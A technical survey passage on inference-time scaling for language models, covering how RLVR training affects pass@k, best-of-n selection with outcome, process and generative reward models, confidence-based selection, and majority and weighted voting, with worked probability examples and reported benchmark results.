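A model's average pass@k can also fall even though it has gained new abilities, because it may learn to solve some problems while forgetting how to solve others. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or all of them. The table shows pass@128 in per cent after 512 steps.

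| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems alone avoided most of the loss. When this training continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but pass@128 on the problems that the base model had never solved kept rising. Part of such a gain can be due to chance, because a base model that fails a problem 128 times may solve it in another 128 attempts. A fair comparison would therefore draw new samples from the base model too. Chance can't explain why the gain kept growing during training, or why it was larger than with training on all problems.

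The same experiments show why new abilities are slow to appear. RLVR changed the models so little that a linear approximation around the base model closely predicted their outputs, but this approximation did not closely predict the outputs of models trained on written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives, but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

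### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, defends the sharpening view with a theorem. In the theorem, a model is a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across all problems, and training shifts probability between them. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

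Suppose a general strategy solves 90% of the problems in a benchmark, a special strategy solves the other 10%, and the base model uses each strategy half of the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Training then makes the model use the general strategy 95% of the time and the special one 5%. Pass@1 rises to 86%, but pass@10 falls to 94% because the trained model seldom uses the special strategy. It can still solve every problem, so its pass@k approaches 100% as $k$ grows, but more slowly than the base model's.

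Liu proves that a crossover must happen if, in addition, the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. A crossover doesn't always follow, because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without any loss. The theorem also shows that two pass@k curves can't cross more often than the corresponding Cover@τ curves.

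The theorem's weak point is that it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new one, as the model in the robot puzzles apparently did. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems is therefore partly built into the assumptions.

### Training directly for pass@k

Ordinary RLVR rewards average accuracy, so its objective does not favor preserving a strategy that helps on only a few problems. In the example with two strategies, the best mixture for pass@1 uses the general strategy every time, which gives 90% for both pass@1 and pass@10. The best mixture for pass@10 uses the general strategy 56% of the time, which raises pass@10 to 99.9% but lowers pass@1 to 55%. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from the training objective rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

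Several groups have trained models for pass@k instead. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with the first such method and describes the main aim as keeping a model's answers diverse. The effect follows from the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Training for pass@1 gives every problem a weight of 1. With $k=8$, problem A gets a weight of 0.66 and problem B a weight of 6.9, so the same small increase in $p$ counts about ten times as much on B. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses $k$ to control the amount of sharpening, with a method that doesn't require generating groups of $k$ answers during training.

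*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains how the method of Tang and colleagues assigns credit. Each answer's credit is the group's score with that answer minus the score without it, where a group scores 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer never changes the score, and a right one changes it only if all the others are wrong. The model therefore learns only from groups with exactly one success, which for groups of eight happens about 20% of the time on problem A and 14% on problem B. When every answer fails, the method gives no signal, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, as with ordinary GRPO.

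## Best-of-n: choosing an answer with a reward model

### The procedure

Best-of-n takes a prompt $x$, a number of candidates $n$ and a reward model $r$, and has four steps.

1. Draw $n$ independent samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the prompt, at a temperature above zero.
2. Give the reward model the prompt and each sample in turn, and record the score $s_i = r(x, y_i)$.
3. Find the sample with the highest score. If several samples tie, pick one of them at random.
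4. Return that sample and discard the others.

The candidates don't affect each other's scores, so a system can generate and score them all in parallel. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts it with rejection sampling, which begins with the same steps but then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. The textbook adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use techniques related to best-of-n.

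### From two candidates to many

With two candidates, best-of-n gives a right answer if both are right, or if one is right and the scorer prefers it. These cases have probabilities $p^2$ and $2p(1-p)a$, where $a$ is the share of mixed pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The accuracy is therefore

$$p^2+2p(1-p)a \;=\; p+p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

On problem A, where $p$ is 0.3, a scorer with $a=0.8$ gives $0.09+0.42\times0.8=0.426$, compared with 0.3 for a single sample and 0.51 for pass@2. The second form of the formula shows the gain over a single sample, which is zero if the scorer does no better than a coin toss ($a=0.5$).

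With more than two candidates, the pairwise accuracy $a$ no longer determines the result, because a right answer has to outscore even the highest-scoring wrong one. Consider two invented scorers that both have $a=0.8$ on problem A. The first places a fifth of the right answers below all the wrong ones and the other right answers at the top. Its accuracy is $1-0.76^n+0.06^n$, because 24% of samples are right answers with a top score, and without one of these it succeeds only if all $n$ samples are underrated right answers. The second scorer places a fifth of the wrong answers, which make up 14% of samples, above all the right ones. It succeeds only if none of these is drawn and at least one sample is right, so its accuracy is $0.86^n-0.56^n$. The table shows the results in per cent.

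| Candidates | Pass@n | Scorer that underrates some right answers | Scorer that overrates some wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 29.0 |
| 64 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | under 0.01 |

A test on pairs of answers can't tell these scorers apart, although one is nearly perfect with 64 candidates and the other is useless.

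### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

Best-of-n turns the model's distribution over answers, $\pi$, into a new distribution, $\pi^{(n)}$, in which high-scoring answers are more likely. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi^{(n)}(y)\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Researchers use it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since a small divergence suggests that the model keeps abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

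$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the proof, suppose that no two answers have the same score. Arrange all possible answers from the lowest score to the highest along a line from 0 to 1, and give each one a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line and taking the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-n takes the answer at the rightmost of $n$ random points. All $n$ points lie to the left of a position $v$ with probability $v^n$, so the rightmost point has the density $nv^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between this density and the uniform density of a single point is

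$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log v\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The answer shows only which segment the point fell in, not its exact position. Discarding information never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between the answer distributions is at most this value.

The bound is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 1.20 for eight and 3.17 for 64. The density $nv^{n-1}$ is never greater than $n$, so best-of-n can make any given answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. On problem B, where $p$ is 0.02, best-of-8 therefore can't be right more than 16% of the time, whatever the scorer. (Pass@8 gives a slightly tighter limit of 14.9%.)

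The bound is exact only if every segment shrinks to a point, meaning that no single answer has positive probability. For a language model, it is close to exact when the candidates are unlikely to include duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the candidates. Long chains of reasoning hardly ever repeat word for word, so the bound is close to exact for them.

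The formula can be far off for short answers. If a model can give only two answers, each half of the time, best-of-8 has a divergence of 0.67 nats, but the formula gives 1.20. The true value never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as an equality. Tied scores also reduce the divergence. A perfect checker with random tie-breaking only removes wrong answers, so on problem A the divergence stays below $\log(1/0.3)\approx1.20$ nats for any $n$.

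Beirami and colleagues also prove that the chosen answer outscores a fresh sample with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, counting ties as half, because each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to score highest. The limit is 89% for eight candidates and 98% for 64. It applies to good and bad reward models alike, so a high win rate by the reward model's own scores isn't evidence that the answers are correct.

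### Estimating accuracy from one scored pool

An evaluator can reuse one pool of answers to estimate best-of-$n$ performance for different values of $n$. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on question answering with a web browser, introduced an estimator that does this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) writes it as an average over all subsets of size $n$.

Draw $N$ samples, score them and sort them from highest to lowest. The sample at rank $j$ wins in a subset if the subset includes it and takes its other $n-1$ members from the $N-j$ samples below it. If $e_j$ is 1 when the sample at rank $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

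$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-n+1}\frac{\binom{N-j}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,e_j$$

Suppose that two of eight samples are correct, at ranks 2 and 5. For $n=4$, the weights of the first five ranks are 35/70, 20/70, 10/70, 4/70 and 1/70, so the estimated accuracy is 21/70, or 30%. If the correct samples were at ranks 1 and 2, the estimate would be 55/70, or 78.6%, which is also the pass@4 estimate for these samples. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses the same weights to compute exact best-of-n accuracy for image generators. Bhatnagar notes that with a perfect scorer, the formula becomes the usual pass@k estimator.

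This works because a separate answer key determines $e_j$. If an evaluator has no answer key and reports the winner's own score, noise in the scores biases the result upward. If eight equally good answers receive scores with normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the true value. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that with a fixed set of $K$ independent scores per candidate, an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected score is possible only if the selection uses fewer than $K$ of them. Otherwise, the evaluator has to score the winner again.

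Scoring the chosen answer again doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistakes as the original scorer. In Bhatnagar's study, a vision-language model chose the best of 16 images from a base model. People found these choices 5.5 percentage points less accurate than single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. An automatic judge of the same kind as the scorer showed no difference, because it accepted more of the scorer's mistakes. The study tested images rather than mathematics, but the same problem can arise wherever one language model selects answers and a similar one grades them.

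### Outcome models

An outcome model gives a whole answer one score. Nichols and colleagues applied this idea to storytelling in 2020, and Cobbe and colleagues brought it to mathematical reasoning in 2021. Shen and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time as Cobbe and colleagues, using one model both to write solutions and to rank them.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 grade-school problems with worked solutions. They then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem and labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. They trained a second model to predict these labels. This method avoided human grading of the reasoning, but some solutions labelled correct had reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

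The team fine-tuned the first model for only two passes over the training problems. With further training, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but its solutions became less varied, so fewer problems had at least one correct solution among 100 attempts. The scorer did better when it learned to predict correctness after every token rather than only at the end. The team suspects that this encourages the scorer to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

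A large solution writer with a small scorer worked much better than the reverse, which suggested to the team that the scorer often relied on fairly crude cues. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as candidates were added, up to about 400, and then fell. This fits the overrating scorer in the invented example.

Brown and colleagues tested selection on their much larger pools. They chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the MATH problems using a reward model called ArmoRM, a majority vote, and a vote weighted by the reward scores. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one extra problem out of 128.

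ArmoRM had scored well on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Its failure here shows that a good result on pairs doesn't guarantee good selection from a large pool. But ArmoRM was built to predict general human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well scorers trained on mathematics can do.

### Process models

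A process model scores each step of an answer, so its training data needs labels showing which steps are sound. There are three common ways to get them. For PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels, people marked the steps and stopped at the first error. For Math-Shepherd, a language model wrote several continuations from each step, and the step counted as sound if any of them reached the right answer. A strong language model can also judge the steps directly.

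Best-of-n needs one score per answer, so the user has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them treats each score as the chance that the step is sound, but it penalises long answers. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, lower than the 0.49 for two steps scored 0.7 each. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but a single mistake gives the whole answer a low score even if the model later corrects it. Taking the last score allows for corrections, provided that this score also reflects earlier errors.

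Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use the last score and build the tracking into the model. For each step, their model, called RSP, predicts the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound argument and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a faulty one. If $g_t$ is the probability that the argument is sound after step $t$, then

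$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad g_0=1$$

For example, if $g$ is 0.9 and the next step has an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0, $g$ falls to 0.18. If the step after that corrects the mistake, with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a $\beta$ of 0.9, $g$ rises to 0.91. The training data includes step labels and final-answer labels, and the final-answer labels also affect the earlier steps through this chain.

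The team compared scorers on MATH500 answers written by six language models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 candidates. The last column is for a small Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Scorer | Training labels | Six models | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | – | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Plain process model | Steps | 69.1 | 46.0 |
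| Outcome-trained model (OVM) | Final answers | 73.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, much larger set | 74.1 | 61.0 |
| RSP | Steps and final answers | 74.4 | 63.3 |

Choosing among the distilled model's answers with the plain process model was worse than drawing a single sample. One likely reason is that reasoning models often make mistakes and then fix them, while PRM800K's labels stop at the first error. RSP can model these repairs, but its advantage comes more from final-answer labels. Removing its ability to model repairs lowered the six-model average by only 0.8 points, while training it on final-answer labels alone gave 74.2%, almost the same as training it on both kinds of label.

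Step labels therefore seem to help little in choosing among finished answers, but they helped more in other tasks. Without them, RSP's score on an error-finding test fell from 65.8% to 56.2%, and its accuracy in beam search, which scores unfinished answers and continues only the best ones, fell by 2.7 points.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, question whether steps should be scored on soundness, since a sound step may not help solve the problem and an incomplete one may contain the key idea. They instead measure how much starting from a partial solution raises the chance of solving the problem. Six small models each attempted a problem eight times with the partial solution and eight times without it, and the difference in success rates gave the partial solution's value. They then trained a scorer on 280,000 comparisons between partial solutions to the same problem.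 For best-of-n, they treat a finished answer as if it were a partial solution.

This scorer was the most accurate or close to it across four language models and pools of up to 128 candidates, and its lead was clearest in large pools. It also ranked the best-placed wrong answer lower than the other scorers did, and that ranking determines performance when n is large.

The difference was largest in beam search on MATH500 with a Llama model. When the number of candidates increased from 20 to 100, accuracy fell from 40% to 23% with a plain process model but rose from 68% to 74% with the new scorer.

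### Generative selectors

The scorers described so far judge each candidate separately. A generative selector is a language model that reads all the candidates together, writes out a comparison and picks one. It can find a step where two solutions differ and work out which is right. All the candidates have to fit in the prompt, which limits how many the selector can compare at once.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to choose among several solutions to a problem. They collected problems that the model solved less than half of the time and put 2 to 16 of its solutions into each prompt. At least one solution in each prompt was correct, but no more than half were. The model received a reward for choosing a correct one. They trained separate versions on mathematics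 and programming.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with eight candidates from the original Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is a high-school mathematics tournament, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B selector, untrained | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
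| 1.7B selector, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B selector, untrained | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Pass@8 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

Without training, the small model chose hardly better than chance. In mathematics, training brought it almost level with a model nearly five times its size. On the two AIME contests, its lead over a majority vote was less than two points, or about half a problem out of 30, so it may be due to chance. On HMMT, where voting did no better than one sample, the lead was 11 points. Even there, the selector closed only about 40% of the gap between one sample and pass@8.

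The mathematics selector also worked on answers from a stronger model. With eight candidates from Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on HMMT from 40.4% to 56.3%. A majority vote reached 50.0%, and pass@8 was 56.7%, so a model can apparently learn to recognise solutions that it would seldom produce itself.

Results were weaker in programming, where the selector trained on that task reached only 36.8% on LiveCodeBench. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give noisier training labels than mathematical answers do, and that comparing programs means considering more things, such as unusual inputs and running time.

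### Selection by the model's own confidence

Some methods score answers using the language model's own token probabilities instead of a separate scorer. The simplest score is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which Chen and colleagues used in 2021 with modest success. Another is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. A newer score, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution.

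A model can be confident about a sentence because it follows from the argument or because the wording is familiar. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate the two. They drew ten answers per question from three small models and selected the most confident one. They then repeated the selection with scores that ignored some or all of the connections between steps, either by scoring each step without access to the earlier ones or by shuffling the sentences. They also tried a scoring model with only 0.5 billion parameters, too weak to follow a complex argument. If confidence reflects the logic of an answer, all of these changes should make the selection much worse.

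Kim and Kim conclude that the changes made little difference and that confidence mostly reflects fluency. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 is weak evidence for this. It was 95.6% with intact answers and stayed between 95.0% and 95.6% in all these tests, but with accuracy this high, most of the ten candidates are probably right on most problems, so even a random choice would do well.

Harder questions, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, give a better test. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that set fell from 52.0% to 45.5% when it scored the steps separately, to 44.4% when the sentences were out of order, and to 32.8% with the tiny scoring model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.2% to 39.4% when the steps were scored separately. These losses are substantial, so confidence seems to carry some information about the reasoning as well as the wording.

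Some of the study's figures are inconsistent, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. For example, one table lists Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics as 36%, while another lists the three models' average on the same benchmark as 90%.

Kim and Kim also propose a score meant to isolate the reasoning. It is ordinary self-certainty minus half its value when the model sees neither the question nor the earlier steps. They report an average improvement of 0.4 points over self-certainty, but in their detailed results for intact answers, the new score does worse than self-certainty on all five benchmarks, by 0.05 to 1.3 points.

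## Choosing by majority vote

A reward model takes compute to train and run, so it is worth using only if it chooses better than a method that needs no scorer. The usual baseline is a majority vote over the samples' final answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed it for chains of reasoning in 2022 and called it self-consistency.

### Counting final answers

The software draws $n$ samples, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each and returns the one with the most votes, picking at random if several tie:

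$$\hat{a} = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$$

The answer with the most votes wins, even if it gets no more than half. Only final answers count, so two samples that reach 42 by different arguments both vote for 42. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives no vote to responses without a usable final answer.

Voting works only if software can check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and manageable in mathematics, where the software must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. It is difficult for programs, proofs and essays, because two good ones rarely match.

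Evaluators can estimate voting accuracy from a pool of samples, much as they estimate pass@k. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) defines Maj@k as the average accuracy of a vote over random selections of $k$ samples, where a tie between $m$ answers that include the right one counts as $1/m$. Suppose a pool has five samples, of which two give the right answer, two give the same wrong answer and one gives a different wrong answer. There are ten ways to select three samples. The right answer wins the vote in three of them and is in a three-way tie in four, so Maj@3 is about 43%, while pass@3 is 90% because nine of the ten selections include a right answer.

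### Convergence to the modal answer

Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a sample ends in the final answer $a$, regardless of the reasoning before it. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for each answer $a$ approaches $q(a)$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. With enough samples, majority voting therefore selects the most probable answer, called the modal answer, whether it is right or wrong.

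*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, to work out how fast this happens. Let $\delta$ be the difference in probability between the modal answer and the runner-up. For any one rival, score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least $\delta$, and the rival can win only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality gives

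$$P(\text{total} \le 0) \;\le\; e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The sum of these bounds over all rival answers is an upper bound on the chance that the vote doesn't pick the modal answer. Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the margin requires about four times as many samples.

On problem A, the model gives the tempting mistake 40% of the time and the right answer only 30% of the time, so the mistake is its most common answer. The table shows success rates in per cent. The last column is for a problem on which the model is also right 30% of the time, but its wrong answers are all different.

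| Samples | Pass@n, problem A | Vote, problem A | Vote, mistakes all different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 94 | 37 | 77 |
| 64 | over 99.9 | 17 | over 99.9 |
| 256 | over 99.9 | 3 | over 99.9 |

On problem A, voting helps a little at first, because the rare mistakes seldom get two votes, so they rarely win and the right answer wins more often. With more samples, the tempting mistake wins increasingly often because it is more common than the right answer.

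The last column shows that a right answer can win with far less than half of the votes if the errors are spread over many different answers. Voting could even solve problem B, where the model is right 2% of the time, if every wrong answer were less common than the right one. But if each wrong answer had a probability of 1%, voting would need a few thousand samples to be reliable.

Bay and Yearick suggest that voting needs roughly $1/\sum_a q(a)^2$ samples, a quantity they call the effective number of answers. On problem A this is about 4, close to the six samples at which voting does best. But the rule doesn't account for the margin between the top two answers. If the right answer has a probability of 51% and the only wrong answer has 49%, the effective number is about 2, but a vote of two is no better than one sample, and reliably identifying the more likely answer takes thousands of samples.

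### The measured gap between coverage and voting

As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of benchmark problems for which the model's most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick compared this limit with coverage. They used the GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues released and 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a one-billion-parameter model. The table gives their results as percentages.

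| Model and problems | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

On MATH-500, voting accuracy hardly changed after about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. The model solved only 20% of these problems in more than half of its attempts, so most of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong. The 43-point gap between voting and coverage probably overstates what a better selector could gain, since 256 attempts by such a small model will include some lucky guesses.

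These are small models from 2024 without reasoning training, but newer reasoning models show a gap too. In Toshniwal and colleagues' HMMT results, the gap was 28 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 for Qwen3-8B. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) tested six models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that pass@32 averaged 14.4 points above pass@1. The difference was largest for small models on hard problems and smallest for strong models already scoring close to 100%.

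Voting can add little accuracy because a model already makes few errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), majority voting over eight answers raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for four models with reasoning and 3.5 points for four without. But the reasoning models started at about 95–96% and the others at 84–90%, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the much harder AIME problems, the reasoning models gained 9.2 points and the others 4.7.

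With a stronger model, the right answer can be the most common one on more problems, which raises the limit of majority voting. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) illustrates this with results from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems with 50 problems a year. The 2024 winner solved 29 with 48 votes per problem, and the 2025 winner solved 34 with 64 samples and a specially trained selector. In 2026, an off-the-shelf model solved 42 with only eight votes, while the top entry solved 46. The problems change each year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

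Voting is riskier on multiple-choice questions because the errors are spread over only a few options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting made success less likely on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model that was barely better than chance without voting.

Counting the questions that voting hurts exaggerates the harm, however. If a model is right 10% of the time on three questions and 60% on a fourth, a large vote loses 10 points on each of the first three but gains 40 on the fourth, so average accuracy rises. Voting only on the questions where it helps would raise accuracy further, but the study found no way to identify them. Agreement among the samples didn't track correctness, and rules based on agreement or entropy changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always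 taking 64 votes.

### Does more varied sampling help?

Bay and Yearick recommend making the answers more varied, for example with a higher temperature or different prompts, instead of drawing more of them. They predict this will raise the limit of voting accuracy but haven't tested it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that there is no systematic reason for variety to help a vote, and that it can hurt. With a perfect checker, any chance of a right answer is useful, but voting works only if the right answer is the most common.

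The second argument is stronger. More variety helps on problem A only if it lowers the tempting mistake's share by at least ten points more than it lowers the right answer's. If it lowers both by five points, the mistake still wins.

Using several models is a more promising source of variety, because different models may make different mistakes. *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies 11 models on four reasoning benchmarks, with at least 80 answers per model for each problem set, and gives a method for finding the best weight for each model in a combined vote. If three models each give a different wrong answer most often, but all sometimes give the right one, the combined vote can be right even though each model's own vote would be wrong.

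### Voting against best-of-n and revision

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (earlier titled *Think Deep, Think Fast*), compared voting with more elaborate methods that don't use a trained scorer. They tested six reasoning models, including five trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and five ordinary models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison with voting covered MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, with up to 100 samples per question for reasoning models and 256 for the others. They also tested other methods on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where they had to omit voting.

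For the distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, voting beat almost every other method, including best-of-n, repeated revision of one answer, and a "mixture of agents" that combines several responses into a new one. For Llama-3.3-70B, some of the elaborate methods occasionally beat voting, but even with 256 samples the model didn't match the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

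Best-of-n had a weak scorer in this comparison. The model that wrote the answers also judged them. The prompt told it to be very harsh and give a score from −100 to 100, and the team averaged three such scores. A model that writes a faulty argument may well also give it a high score. The team acknowledges that trained reward models might change the results. It also ran the revision methods only once because of their cost, so those results are noisy.

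Best-of-n is also more sensitive to scoring errors than a vote, because a single inflated score can decide the outcome. The team suspects that revision has limited benefit because outside feedback distracts a reasoning model from a sound line of argument. Further rounds may also have less to fix because the model already checks and corrects itself within each sample.

The same study found that a reasoning model's correct answers to a question tended to be shorter than its incorrect ones and to contain fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps". A simple classifier using such words reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for another. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were right, because a classifier that labels every answer as correct would also score 0.86 if 76% of the answers were correct.

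Trained selectors can beat voting, as the one from Toshniwal and colleagues did on HMMT. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) proposes a useful way to express such a lead, as a share of the gap between voting and coverage:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{selector accuracy} - \text{vote accuracy}}{\text{pass@}n - \text{vote accuracy}}$$

On HMMT, $\eta$ is 40% for answers from Qwen3-1.7B and 94% for answers from Qwen3-8B. The 94% figure is very uncertain because the gap for Qwen3-8B was only about two problems wide. A scorer that does worse than voting has a negative $\eta$. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that selecting answers by the model's own confidence, which requires no trained scorer, generally beat a plain vote.

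### Weighting votes by score

A weighted vote combines counting with a reward model. Each sample adds its weight to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. If the scores $s_i$ lie between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i^{\gamma}$$

The study of formal geometry uses a rule of this kind with calibrated scores. With $\gamma=0$, the rule is a plain vote. As $\gamma$ grows, the highest-scoring samples count for more, until the result is the same as with best-of-n.

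With many samples, the answer with the highest product of probability and average weight wins. On problem A, the right answer therefore wins if its average weight is more than 4/3 times that of the tempting mistake. This condition is much easier to meet than that of best-of-n, where the best-scoring right answer has to outscore every wrong one.

A weighted vote can favor the right answer even with the scorer that overrates a fifth of the wrong answers, which makes best-of-n useless with 64 candidates. If the scorer gives those answers 0.9, the other wrong ones 0.2 and every right answer 0.6, the tempting mistake has an average score of 0.34. With $\gamma=1$, the vote gives the mistake an average weight of $0.4\times0.34=0.136$ per sample and the right answer $0.3\times0.6=0.18$.

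Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that a weighted vote can fail even with a perfect reward model. In their example, a mediocre answer that deserves a score of 0.5 beats the best answer because it is much more common. If weights equal scores, being four times as common is enough. This matters for tasks with partial credit. If every wrong answer deserves a score of 0, a perfect reward model with these weights gives wrong answers no votes.

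### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority, the main proposal of Di and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the vote to decide which answers the reward model can choose from. It has four steps.

1. Draw $n$ samples and count how often each final answer occurs.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold $t$.
3. Score the remaining answers with the reward model.
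4. Return the answer with the highest score, or the top $k$ if the user can submit several.

The idea is that a reward model is less reliable on unusual answers because its training data contains few like them. On problem A, a threshold of 10% leaves only the right answer and the tempting mistake, so the reward model only has to score the right answer above that mistake.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference in true quality between the best possible answer and the one returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there is a single best answer, with probability $p$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's samples, and $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ its error on the best answer. With $t=3p/4$ and one returned answer, the proof gives

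$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{p}} + \frac{5}{p}\,e^{-np/32}$$

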